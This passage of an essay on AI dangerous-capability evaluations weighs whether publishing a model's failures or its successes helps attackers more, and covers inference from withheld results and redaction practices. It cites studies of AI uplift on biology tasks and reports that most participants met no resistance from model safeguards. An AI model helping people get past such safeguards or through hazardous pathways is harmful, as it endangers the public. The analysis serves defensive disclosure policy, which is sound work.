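The four-step model gives the same results. If someone publishes what the attacker needs for step three, and his chance there rises from 0.1 to 0.9, his overall chance rises by about 0.40, even with no other help. Publishing what he needs to raise his chance at step four from 0.7 to 0.9 instead would add only about 0.01. If his chance at step two were also 0.1, publishing what he needs for step three would add just 0.05, because he would still usually fail at step two.

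A failure report doesn't supply any of these pieces. After reading it, the attacker still has a 0.1 chance at step three and, unless he gets help, a 0.05 chance overall. So the puzzle argument is a much weaker reason to withhold the report than to withhold the piece itself.

Pointing out the hard step can still lead someone who means no harm to supply the solution. Lewis and colleagues observe that people who don't want to misuse hazardous information, or aren't able to, may still produce it. A scientist who reads that models fail at a particular step might see a useful research problem, solve it for a legitimate purpose and publish the solution. The attacker would then have the solution without having looked for it. This is more likely if the step is also a common obstacle in ordinary research, but in that case scientists probably know about it already.

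Lewis and colleagues also argue that information can be particularly hazardous if it substitutes for another resource that attackers lack. An example would be written guidance that could take the place of a trained colleague. A failure report is a poor substitute for a colleague, but it can replace some trial and error. Its value depends on how much time and resources that trial and error would have taken, which is far more for laboratory work than for most software tasks.

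The value of a report can also change after publication. The report is worth about 0.01 to the attacker if no effective help with step three exists, but about 0.30 if such help becomes available while the report is still accurate. Crawford and colleagues warn that harmless information can become dangerous when technology advances. Their warning applies best to lasting facts, such as how often people complete a step without AI. If the new help is a better AI model, the old model's failure no longer matters much.

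### Negative knowledge in trade secret law

American trade secret law offers a precedent for treating knowledge of failure as valuable. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) is a model law for states to adopt. It defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. According to the official comment, the definition covers information that is valuable "from a negative viewpoint", such as the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

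Earlier law gave less protection to knowledge of what doesn't work. According to *Severed Knowledge* (2025), an article by the law firm Jones Day, an influential 1939 summary of American law required a trade secret to be in active use, which effectively excluded such knowledge. The law is still unsettled in places. In Waymo v. Uber, a dispute over self-driving cars, the judge asked whether engineers had to get lobotomies before starting their next job. The lawyer Maxwell Pritt interprets this as partly asking whether they had to forget what had failed, and thinks California and federal law give no simple answer.

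The economic reasoning is easier. Giri, Pastor and Freed explain in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* that anyone who knows the dead ends can avoid spending time and money on them.

Under the model law, a court order against someone who misuses a secret should generally last only as long as his head start over honest competitors. This suggests measuring a failure report's worth by the time an attacker would have needed to learn the same thing himself. That might be a day for a software task, or more than a year for a large laboratory trial.

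A head start is useless to someone who can't act on it. In one case the drafters cite, an appeals court upheld a refusal to issue an order, partly because an explosion at a plant had kept the alleged wrongdoer from using his head start. Under Premise 4, much the same is true of an attacker who can't get help.

The analogy fails in an important way, however, because a company can replace a process that doesn't work, while an attacker who learns that a model fails at step three still has to complete that step. Knowing about the failure only saves him the effort of trying that model. To gain more, he has to learn that step three is his bottleneck and that something else would get him past it, and he can't learn either of those things from the model's failure.

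The comparison is weak in other ways too. The law doesn't protect information that is readily available in published materials, and much of what attackers could learn about hard steps is already in print. A chemical process that fails this year will probably still fail next year, but a model's successor may soon succeed where it failed. The law shows that a failure can be worth keeping secret, but not how much knowing about a particular failure is worth to an attacker.

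Keeping failures secret also has a drawback. In *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, Ferzacca (2020) complains that companies keep failed work from engineers who could use it, and proposes contracts that would let competitors share it. For dangerous capabilities, the people who could use information about failures include those who design defences.

### Failures that deter

A failure report may persuade an attacker not to try. Someone who expected the model to take him through all four steps might have thought his chances were good. Once he learns that it can't help with step three, and that his chance without help is about 0.05, he may give up, or he may turn to a different kind of attack.

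In the model, deterring an attacker who has no help prevents a 0.05 chance of success, while pointing another attacker to effective help adds as much as 0.30. A report would therefore have to deter about six attackers without help for each one it points to help before the two effects cancelled out. If the attacker pointed to help already suspected steps two and three, the ratio would be about four to one. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it is more likely to be this high where effective help is scarce, because weak attackers may be numerous and most of them would have nobody to turn to.

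Nobody appears to have documented an attacker who gave up after reading that an AI model had failed. The nearest support for the idea that such reports deter attackers is an assumption in Righetti's estimates, which is an expert's judgement rather than an observation. Righetti expects that if AI systems became much more helpful, the share of people who try to make a virus in a given year would double among those with less training but stay the same among biologists with doctorates. If beginners are more likely to try when the work seems easier, they should be less likely to try when it seems harder.

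Some indirect historical evidence suggests that public statements can change what attackers want. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful, then developed and used them. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons also grew out of American concern. Since publicity encouraged attackers in both cases, news of failure could plausibly discourage them. But news that a model failed is a much weaker signal than a great power's fear, and a determined attacker may wait for the next model.

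### Controls at the hard step

Defenders can use the same information. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a bottleneck in a cyberattack as a stage where the attacker faces significant hurdles, so the defender has more opportunity to disrupt the attack. They also want defenders to use their framework to test whether a defence makes attacks more expensive. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a similar approach to biology. It maps pathways to harm, marks where planning turns into physical work, and sets out a policy toolkit for two of the pathways.

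The product model supports the usual advice to put controls at the hard step, even though halving the attacker's chance at any step halves his overall chance. Reducing step one from 0.9 to 0.45 does as much good as reducing step three from 0.1 to 0.05. If a control works by making a step harder, defenders might as well put it wherever that is cheapest.

The hard step matters most because help there raises an attacker's chance of success the most. If defenders block help with step three, the hard step, his best option is help with step four, which gives him a chance of about 0.065. If they block help with step four instead, he can still reach 0.45 by getting help with step three. Controls on services and safeguards on AI models therefore do the most good when they keep people from getting past the hard step. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches a compatible conclusion, that the steps to a biological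 release should be sufficiently difficult and not easily bypassed.

A developer can use a failure at the bottleneck to decide what to test next. If the current model can't do step three, a later model that can is more worrying, even if its scores on the other steps have hardly changed. Righetti's report applies this idea to three technical barriers and proposes a threshold of AI capability for each. Righetti estimates that a model that crossed two of the thresholds would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody added safeguards. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%. The estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's range for the higher-risk case is 0.15% to 13%, but they give developers a reason to watch those barriers closely.

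How much this benefits defenders depends on whether they act before attackers do. If help with step three is already well guarded, a public report is useless to the attacker because it points him to help he can't get. If the help is unguarded, he may be able to act within days, while a new screening rule could take years. Millett warns against publicly disclosing a weakness in a DNA screening tool before there is a fix. A model's failure has no equivalent fix, because it isn't a weakness in a defence. But when a failure shows that unguarded help is all an attacker lacks, it makes sense to tell the people who could guard that help before publishing the result.

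## Whether failures or successes are more dangerous to publish

Evaluators who withheld a model's failures would still publish its successes, so withholding makes sense only if the failures are more dangerous to publish. Sometimes they are, depending largely on how much of the attack pathway the model can already complete.

### Why successes look worse

An attacker who reads that a model completed step three has found help with it, provided he can get the model to cooperate. If he reads that the model failed, he still has to find help. Only news of a success can therefore satisfy premise 4 by itself.

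A success also shows that something can be done, which Bostrom counts as an idea hazard. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how quickly such news can lead others to the next idea. Before scientists discovered nuclear fission, only two physicists in six years had thought of the chain reaction that a bomb needs. After the discovery became public in January 1939, three more thought of it independently within about a week. Leo Szilard, one of the first two, tried to persuade the others to keep quiet, but a French team published articles in March and April. A week after the second article, Germany held a secret meeting on fission and immediately started a secret project in its war office.

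This sequence doesn't prove that the articles caused the German project. Ord thinks the chain reaction was very easy to discover once people knew about fission, so silence might have gained little time. A model's success at one step of a familiar pathway is also a much smaller surprise than fission was.

Reporting a success can also show an attacker which model to use, while reporting a failure only rules one model out. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to name the models they tested, but not to draw undue attention to any that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards.

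Successes also stay useful to attackers for longer, because a later model can usually do what an earlier one did, whereas a failure may last only until the next release. The developer may respond to a success by restricting the model. According to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers have added safeguards to their most capable models as a precaution, despite incomplete evidence about the real-world risk. But one developer's safeguards don't affect its competitors' models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

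Finally, reports of success may give attackers confidence. A finding that beginners can now match experts could encourage them, as American warnings once encouraged al-Qaeda.

### A success whose authors called it a hazard

Zhang and colleagues reported roughly this in February 2026. They gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, to be done either with AI models or with only the internet, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, in one condition.

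The paper's headline claim is that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds, not of scores. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so beginners with models gave about three and a half times as many correct answers. They did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, the group without models scored slightly higher, perhaps because everyone had received a key published paper in advance and didn't need a model to find it.

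Beginners with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and beginners without models 5.1%. The comparison slightly favors the beginners, who could take up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

People with models were overconfident, and more confident throughout than those without. When they said they were completely sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. An attacker who gained the same confidence might start an attack they couldn't finish.

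Zhang and colleagues call their own result a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard. They reason that the need for expertise used to keep most people out of dangerous biology, and their study shows that a general-purpose model can supply some of that expertise. People who were deterred by their lack of knowledge might now reconsider.

They published in the interest of what they call informed openness. They argue that concealing the result would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who design governance, training and access controls, who need to know about it before such abilities are widespread. They left out operational detail and reported mainly aggregated results.

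These are good reasons for telling defenders, but the statement doesn't address the option of telling only them. Leaving out operational detail is a precaution that prevents a data hazard, but the headline alone can still draw someone's attention to what models can do. The better argument for publishing is that the news was already out, since TIME had reported ten months earlier that o3 outscored virologists.

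The result most encouraging to an attacker may be that, for 89.6% of the participants with models, Zhang and colleagues found no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because none of the printed prompts for participants' written reflections was about safeguards, and participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. Still, the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines would restrict news that people can exploit a model to trusted networks, even if the news didn't reveal which model or how.

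Liu and colleagues also acknowledged an attention hazard. In their defence, they point out that ABC-Bench covers abilities already documented in public literature and that major AI firms use it before releasing models. The two papers share four authors, so these aren't two independent opinions. But both papers reported successes.

### When one failure is left

The case against publishing successes gets weaker as models improve. Suppose a pathway has ten steps, and a developer publishes an accurate result for each. An attacker can afford outside help with only one step. Before reading the report, he thinks each step is equally likely to be the bottleneck, so he has a 10% chance of choosing correctly. If the bottleneck is among the steps the model failed, the report lets him choose from those steps alone, which gives him a 20% chance if the model failed five steps and a 50% chance if it failed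 two.

| Steps the model failed, out of ten | His chance of choosing the bottleneck | Other steps he must do without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | 8 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

If a report lists nine steps that a model failed at and one that it completed, an attacker learns almost nothing from the failures about where to get help. Even if he got past one of the failed steps himself, he would still have the other eight to do without the model. The success is the useful result for him, because it is the only step where he has gained anything.

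When a model passes nine steps and fails one, an attacker learns little from each pass, especially if earlier models had passed the same steps. The failure is the most useful result in the report because it shows him what he still needs, and the nine passes show that getting it would be worthwhile.

The development of the atomic bomb is an example of how valuable such knowledge can be. According to Ord, the American programme overlooked a basic problem with one of its intended designs for two years, until the British programme pointed it out. The Americans had the resources to act on this information, but the British had also supplied the solution, which a report of a model's failure doesn't do.

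A model's last remaining failure may disappear quickly, as one did within about a month on one of AISI's cyber ranges. If the remaining step requires manual work that no chatbot can do, the failure will last, but an attacker could have guessed it from older literature. Publishing a failure is dangerous when it lasts and nobody expected it. Such failures are probably uncommon, but evaluators can't always recognise one when they publish it.

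### When the passes give the failure away

If readers know every step a developer tested, publishing either the model's passes or its failures reveals the other. In the four-step case, suppose the list of steps is public and the developer says it tested all four. If the developer then reports passes only on steps one, two and four, readers can work out that the model failed step three.

Readers can infer a model's failures from its published successes only if they know the full list of steps, that the developer tested every one, and that each result was a pass or a fail. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) shows how an evaluator can prevent this inference. The benchmark has 107 evaluations, but its developers have published only two paired examples and restrict access to the full set. Someone who learned that a model had passed one evaluation couldn't name the ones it had failed, because they wouldn't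 know what the other evaluations were.

A total score reveals less than a list of passes. If the developer says only that the model passed three of four steps, an attacker has a one-in-four chance of guessing which one it failed. If another report on the same model shows that it passed steps one and two, that chance rises to one in two.

The broad stages of both kinds of attack are public, so a developer who reports success at every stage but one reveals that the model fails at the remaining stage. The list of specific tasks within a stage is often private, so withholding a failure on one of them can still hide it.

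Many results aren't a clear pass or fail. Zhang and colleagues could have reported, from the same data, that beginners with some of the best models still got more than four in five answers wrong. The headline would have been discouraging instead of alarming. The framing matters for an attention hazard, which depends on what readers notice as well as what they could work out.

### Two papers, eight days apart

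Zhang and colleagues' success and the null result from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came out eight days apart in February 2026. The two studies used many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so readers could compare the results almost directly.

Someone who read only about the computer-based tasks might conclude that a beginner with a model is nearly an expert. The laboratory trial alone doesn't show whether the models' advice, the beginners' questions or the difficulty of the practical work was to blame. Reading the two papers together makes the practical work a more likely explanation, because beginners in the computer-based study got useful answers from similar models.

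In the four-step case, suppose steps one and two take place on a computer and steps three and four in a laboratory. If one paper reports success on the computer steps and another reports failure to complete the whole pathway, an attacker who reads both can infer that the bottleneck is step three or four, which he couldn't infer from either paper alone. If he had suspected all four steps equally, he would now give each of those two a 50% chance of being the bottleneck.

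The inference is uncertain, however. Models working alone often outscored the beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study, so people were not using the models as well as they could, and the same may have happened in the laboratory. The models in the trial also gave many wrong answers on one task. Neither study tested a real attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who directly study weapons development risk breaking national security laws or treaties, so they often use harmless substitutes. Even if the inference is right, an attacker learns from it only that practical work is hard, which historians of weapons programmes had already said.

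Withholding failures would have suppressed the laboratory trial and left the other paper in print. Attackers and regulators would have seen only the result that encouraged attackers and alarmed regulators. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, warns that relying too much on positive results leads to ineffective policy, and calls for researchers to publish negative results about what AI can do. It isn't specifically about dangerous capabilities, but the point applies here. Withholding successes instead would have discouraged attackers more, but left regulators too calm.

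### Inability claims close to a threshold

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts argue that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability than when it finds that the model has one. This view conflicts with withholding failures. They reason that details of the evaluation are less likely to lead to harm if the evaluator has already checked that the capability is absent, and that outsiders need those details to check the claim. But once a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

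Full reporting is sensible for a model far below the threshold. If the model fails nine steps out of ten, a full report gives an attacker almost no direction and lets outsiders confirm that the model is weak.

The first reason is much weaker when a model fails only one step. The missing capability protects people only if the attacker can't get it elsewhere, and it is now the only one he needs. The second reason is stronger, because a claim that a model can't do something is most likely to be wrong when the model almost can.

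McCaslin and colleagues give sample text in which a score below 60% counts as strong evidence of inability. Suppose a model scores 58% on a test with 48 questions, each marked right or wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 72%, so the model's true score may well be above 60%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further and says that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. A developer who relies on such a score should expect many questions from outsiders.

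If "more transparency" means publishing a score for every step, the experts' rule would require the most detail just before the model crosses the threshold, when knowing which step it still fails is most useful to an attacker. After the model passed the last step, the rule would let the developer publish almost nothing, even though there would be no failure left to reveal.

Outsiders can check much of an inability claim without knowing which step the model failed. They need to know how many attempts the evaluators made, which safeguards were on, how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what result would have changed their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. When a model is near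 a threshold, the name of the failed step is an obvious detail to withhold this way. The public then has to trust the independent body on the point that matters most, but this is a smaller drawback than having to trust the developer alone.

With that change, the experts' view holds up well. Claims that a model can't do something should get more scrutiny than findings that it is dangerous, whatever the model's level of capability. When a model is close to a threshold, though, some of that scrutiny should happen in private.

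### When each kind is more hazardous

Whether failures or successes are more dangerous to publish depends mostly on the share of steps a model can do. Successes are more dangerous when it can do only a few steps, but once it can do nearly all of them, the remaining failure may be more dangerous. Successes are still more reason for worry in biology, where few beginners in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks with or without models. In cybersecurity, models are closer to completing whole pathways, so any remaining failure would be more revealing.

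A published success can attract attackers even if it is only a single headline figure, but a published failure can direct them only if it identifies the step where the model failed. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions that AI assistance varies across the stages of weapons development, but doesn't say in that passage which stages get more help. Attackers can learn from it that models help with something, but they can't use the implied failures.

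The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how well AI systems resist attempts to get around their safeguards, shows how publishers can limit detail without hiding the main result. It grades each system overall but reports results by hazard type only for all systems combined. A reader can see which systems are weak overall and which hazards the systems as a group handle poorly, but not which system is weakest against a particular hazard. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, withholds the finer results partly for security and partly because it can't yet calculate their margins of error. It plans to publish many of them once it can.

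When deciding what to release, MLCommons also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers are. Someone who has no plan yet is more likely to respond to a reported success, because it may persuade him to begin. A reported failure is more useful to a skilled person who has already begun and can do every other step. The first group is far larger, but each person in it is much less likely to succeed, so a publisher can't settle the question by comparing the size of the two groups.

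MLCommons also asked whether attackers lack information or material resources. If they lack information, a model that succeeds may supply it. If they lack equipment or practical skill, the model's success is less useful to them, and a failure that points to the missing resource matters only if they can get it.

Publishing a success is more dangerous when the model is open-weight or has poor safeguards, because attackers can use it at once. If the model can do nearly all of a task and a person or service outside the developer's control can do the rest, publishing the failure is more dangerous.

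## What readers can infer when some results are withheld

An evaluator might publish only failures because it thinks successes are too dangerous to publish, or only successes because it has that worry about failures. A reader who knows which rule the evaluator follows can infer much of what was withheld. For example, if an evaluator publishes every failure and reports nothing for step three, the model probably completed that step.

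### How much silence reveals

Suppose an evaluator withholds every success. It also withholds one failure in ten for unrelated reasons, such as a faulty test or a developer's trade secrets. Before the report comes out, readers think there is a 30% chance that the model completed a given step.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tests, a model succeeds in 300, and the evaluator withholds all of those results. The model fails the other 700, of which the evaluator reports 630 and withholds 70. Readers therefore see no result for 370 tests, 300 of which were successes. When a result is missing, they can raise their estimate of the chance that the model succeeded from 30% to about 81%.

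If the evaluator instead withheld half the successes and half the failures, the missing results would be 150 successes and 350 failures. The chance that a missing result was a success would still be 30%, so readers could not infer anything about whether the model succeeded from the fact that a result was withheld.

How much a withheld result changes readers' estimates depends on the ratio between the rates at which the evaluator withholds successes and failures. Readers start with odds of 3 to 7 that the model succeeded. The evaluator in the first case is ten times as likely to withhold a success as a failure, so withholding the result multiplies those odds by ten, to 30 to 7. The evaluator can lower the ratio by withholding more failures, but this means giving up many results it could otherwise publish.

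| Share of failures withheld, if the evaluator withholds every success | Chance that a missing result is a success | Share of all results that readers never see |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | 81% | 37% |
| 50% | 46% | 65% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

An evaluator who insists on hiding every success can stop readers from learning anything from silence only by publishing no results at all.

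Withholding failures instead, as the argument against publishing them recommends, reveals just as much. Suppose the evaluator withholds every failure and one success in ten. With the same 30% chance of success, a missing result is a failure about 96% of the time. So in the four-step case, publishing passes on the other steps still reveals the failure on step three, even though the evaluator sometimes withholds a pass. For a strong model with a 90% chance of success at each step, a missing result is a failure only about 53% of the time. That is still far above the 10% chance of failure a reader would assume before seeing that the result was missing, and strong models' remaining failures are the ones most worth hiding.

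These figures all assume that readers know the evaluator ran the test. An evaluator might instead test any given step only half the time and not say which steps it tested. Under the first rule, silence would then raise the estimated chance that the model can do the step from 30% to only about 44%, because many unreported steps would never have been tested.

### Silence in the economics of disclosure

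Economists have worked out a more extreme version of this result. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can report or conceal facts about his product but can't lie about them. The buyer knows this and assumes that any fact he conceals is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

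Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, and buyers assume the average, 50, when a seller doesn't disclose it. Sellers of products rated 70 and 90 gain by disclosing, so they do. The undisclosed products are now rated 10, 30 or 50, and their average is 30, so the seller of the product rated 50 has a reason to disclose too. The average then falls to 20, the seller of the product rated 30 discloses, and only the worst product remains undisclosed. Economists call this unravelling.

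Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect when the salesman has withheld something. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes on how company managers release information, explains that investors can no longer treat silence as the worst possible news if disclosure is costly or if the manager may have no news to give.

Institutions don't always behave as the theory predicts. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the best hygiene ratings also tended not to disclose them. Similarly, an AI developer may leave out a dangerous capability test because its model is obviously too weak to pass, and a reader who assumed the developer was hiding a success would be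 wrong.

The salesman has one audience, but an evaluator has at least two, and they may interpret the same missing result differently. A developer normally wants to publish failures because they support its inability claims, so a regulator who sees a gap is likely to suspect a success. But if the developer has a rule of withholding failures, an attacker who knows the rule will conclude that the model failed. With the figures above, the regulator might put the chance of a success at 81% while the attacker puts it at 4%. The developer could correct the regulator privately, but explaining the rule publicly would also show attackers how to interpret the gaps.

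### A sentence cut from the Smyth Report

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth of how it had built the atomic bomb. The officials who vetted the report had written criteria for what it could include. One criterion allowed a fact if competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what they already knew and the news that the project had succeeded. The officials also had to consider what readers could infer from a deletion.

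The Army's first edition of about 1,000 copies contained a sentence saying that an unforeseen problem had very nearly kept the project's reactors at Hanford from operating. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had considered the subject a borderline secret. The edition that Princeton University Press published that September omits the sentence.

A Russian translation came out in January 1946. Its translators said they had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, and other details in the text support this. Yet the translation includes the deleted sentence. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, compared the texts in 1948. He concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had examined the report in great detail, and that the United States had to treat the information as compromised.

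Kramish's comparison shows that the deletion failed to keep the sentence from Soviet readers. It doesn't show that the deletion made them take the problem more seriously, though people often tell this story as evidence that deleting a secret draws attention to it. The translators might have copied the sentence from a 1945 British edition, which also kept it, without noticing that anyone had cut it. The Soviet project also had spies, so it didn't depend on the published text.

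The sentence revealed where the Americans had nearly failed, so it is closer to a failure result than most atomic secrets are. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French bomb, thought such knowledge was the most valuable thing in the report. He believed nothing matters more in a large technical project than knowing in advance which approaches can or can't succeed. He still thought the Americans had been wise to publish, because total silence would have made the public eager for information and led to leaks.

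Cutting a sentence after publication is a poor way to hide it, because anyone who has both versions can read the sentence and see that an editor thought it worth removing. A developer that edits a model report after release takes the same risk, since people may have saved the first version.

### Rules that change with the result

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers cover 18 categories of information from biology tests, and eight of these may move to a different tier depending on the result. Those eight include four of the 11 categories that are normally public: the models tested, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. This flexibility is sensible, because evaluators can't fully judge how hazardous a finding is until they have seen it. But it also lets a reader who knows the tiers infer something from a missing category.

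The Forum recommends naming the model in public unless the results show a weakness that people could exploit to increase biological risk significantly. Readers can therefore treat a missing name as evidence of such a weakness. Suppose 10% of tests find one, and evaluators always withhold the name in those cases. In the other 90%, they withhold it one time in 20, for commercial reasons. A report with no name would then have about a 69% chance of concerning a model with a serious weakness. Readers still wouldn't know which model it was, so this leak may be tolerable unless the evaluator could have tested only two or three models.

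When a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer publishes little more than the overall risk level, readers learn little from the missing detail, because they already know the main result. They can infer more when detail disappears from only one part of a report. The Forum says in a footnote that groups may want to keep the specific branch of biology private, depending on the results. If a developer's previous three reports named the branch and its latest didn't, a careful reader would guess that the latest test had found something there. A thinner report may also suggest that the developer can no longer claim its model is incapable of a dangerous task, since some experts want fuller disclosure behind such claims.

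If a developer changes what it reports depending on the findings, outside reviewers lose detail just when a result is worrying. They also find it harder to compare the developer's successive reports.

The Forum also suggests that evaluators could share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. An evaluator could apply the same delay to every step-level result, pass or fail. Readers could then infer nothing from the delay itself, and some of the failures on AISI's cyber ranges would have been out of date long before 12 months had passed. But outsiders could not use the results to check an inability claim when the model was new and the check would be most useful. A delay would also do little to hide figures that stay accurate, such as how often people complete a step without AI.

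### Gaps that readers can see

Under the STREAM standard, a developer that gives a sensitive detail to an independent body instead of publishing it must confirm in its report that it shared that specific information. A reader can check the report against the standard's 28 criteria and see exactly what is missing. This satisfies Milgrom's second condition, that the audience can detect withholding, so a gap gives the reader more reason to draw conclusions than a vague report would.

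The form of a redaction can reveal information. McCaslin and colleagues print an invented test question and answer with the dangerous parts blacked out. In the redactions, they give the number of steps removed and roughly how many words those steps took up. They include these details to help reviewers judge how demanding the question is, and the details give an attacker very little. But if a developer blacked out the score for step three and printed the scores for the other three steps, the gap would point to step three.

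The standard reduces one source of leakage. Developers lose no marks for omitting a sensitive detail if the independent body provides its statement, so they can omit details of harmless-looking results as well as alarming ones. If they did this only for failures near a danger threshold, readers would soon learn to infer such a failure from the statement.

The wording of the statement matters for the same reason. If the published results show three passes and the body writes that "the omitted results support the claim that the model lacks this capability", it has nearly announced that the model failed the fourth step. The body reveals less if it says that it has seen every step-level result and that the developer's overall conclusion follows from them. If that conclusion is that the model can't complete the pathway, the statement still reveals something, as any claim of inability does.

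An attestation also can't fully replace outside review. STREAM judges how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the tests are good, so a body could truthfully confirm that it received the missing details without checking for a broken grader. A few reviewers working to a deadline may also miss faults that a larger group of readers would find. The public needs to know what the body checked and how long it had.

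### Averages and redactions

SecureBio reports summary statistics to keep developers from training for particular tasks, not to hide passes or failures, so readers can't infer a result from the missing detail. Withholding details as a general practice reveals much less than withholding one awkward number.

An average hides the individual scores only if the evaluator doesn't publish too many of them. In the invented example with three models, model A's raw scores on the four steps were 95%, 90%, 20% and 75%, which average 70%. If a report gave the average and every score except the third, a reader could multiply 70 by four, subtract the other three scores and get 20. Hiding the fourth score as well would leave two unknown scores that add up to 95, so the reader would know at least one was below 50% but not which.

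Very different models can have the same average score, which makes it hard for reviewers to check a developer's claim that its model can't complete the whole pathway. Suppose one model completes each of the four steps half the time, while another always completes steps one and two and never completes steps three and four. Both average 50%. If the steps are independent, the first model has about a 6% chance of completing the pathway in one attempt and about a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. The second model can't complete it at all. A reviewer who sees only the average can't tell which developer's claim is true, and neither can an attacker. Any public average that informed the reviewer would also inform the attacker.

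When SecureBio redacts something from a report, it indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. This helps reviewers, who otherwise can't tell whether they have seen enough to judge the result. If the redactions don't materially affect the conclusions, saying so gives attackers almost no information.

If the redactions do affect the conclusion, a statement saying so can reveal whether the withheld result was a pass or a fail. Suppose SecureBio published passes on steps one, two and four, concluded that the model couldn't complete the pathway, and added that its redactions materially affected this conclusion. Readers would infer that the model had failed step three. SecureBio could avoid this by publishing only the average or by leaving the conclusion out of the public report, but then reviewers would lose the information they wanted to check.

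SecureBio also does not allow developers to redact results to conceal a model's performance or unfavourable findings, though they may ask it to remove confidential business information. As long as SecureBio enforces that limit, readers have less reason to assume that missing results were withheld because they reflected badly on the developer.

### Choosing what to publish before the test

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators who test a model's resistance to misuse to analyse what readers could infer from the information they share. Evaluators should also analyse what readers could infer from the information they leave out.

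ISED also recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. An evaluator could fix these levels before running a test, much as Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and keep to them regardless of the results. The plan would also have to treat all steps alike, because if an evaluator never published anything about step three, readers would learn that the evaluator considered it especially sensitive, even though they couldn't tell how any model had done on it.

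Evaluators can't anticipate every finding when they plan what to publish, and they will want to make an exception for a result that is unexpectedly dangerous. Suppose this happens with one result in 20. If the evaluator publishes everything else, readers can infer that any missing result is dangerous. If the evaluator also withholds a random fifth of the harmless results, a missing result has only about a 21% chance of being dangerous. But reviewers then lose a fifth of the harmless results in every report, which is hard to justify unless the exceptions are very dangerous.
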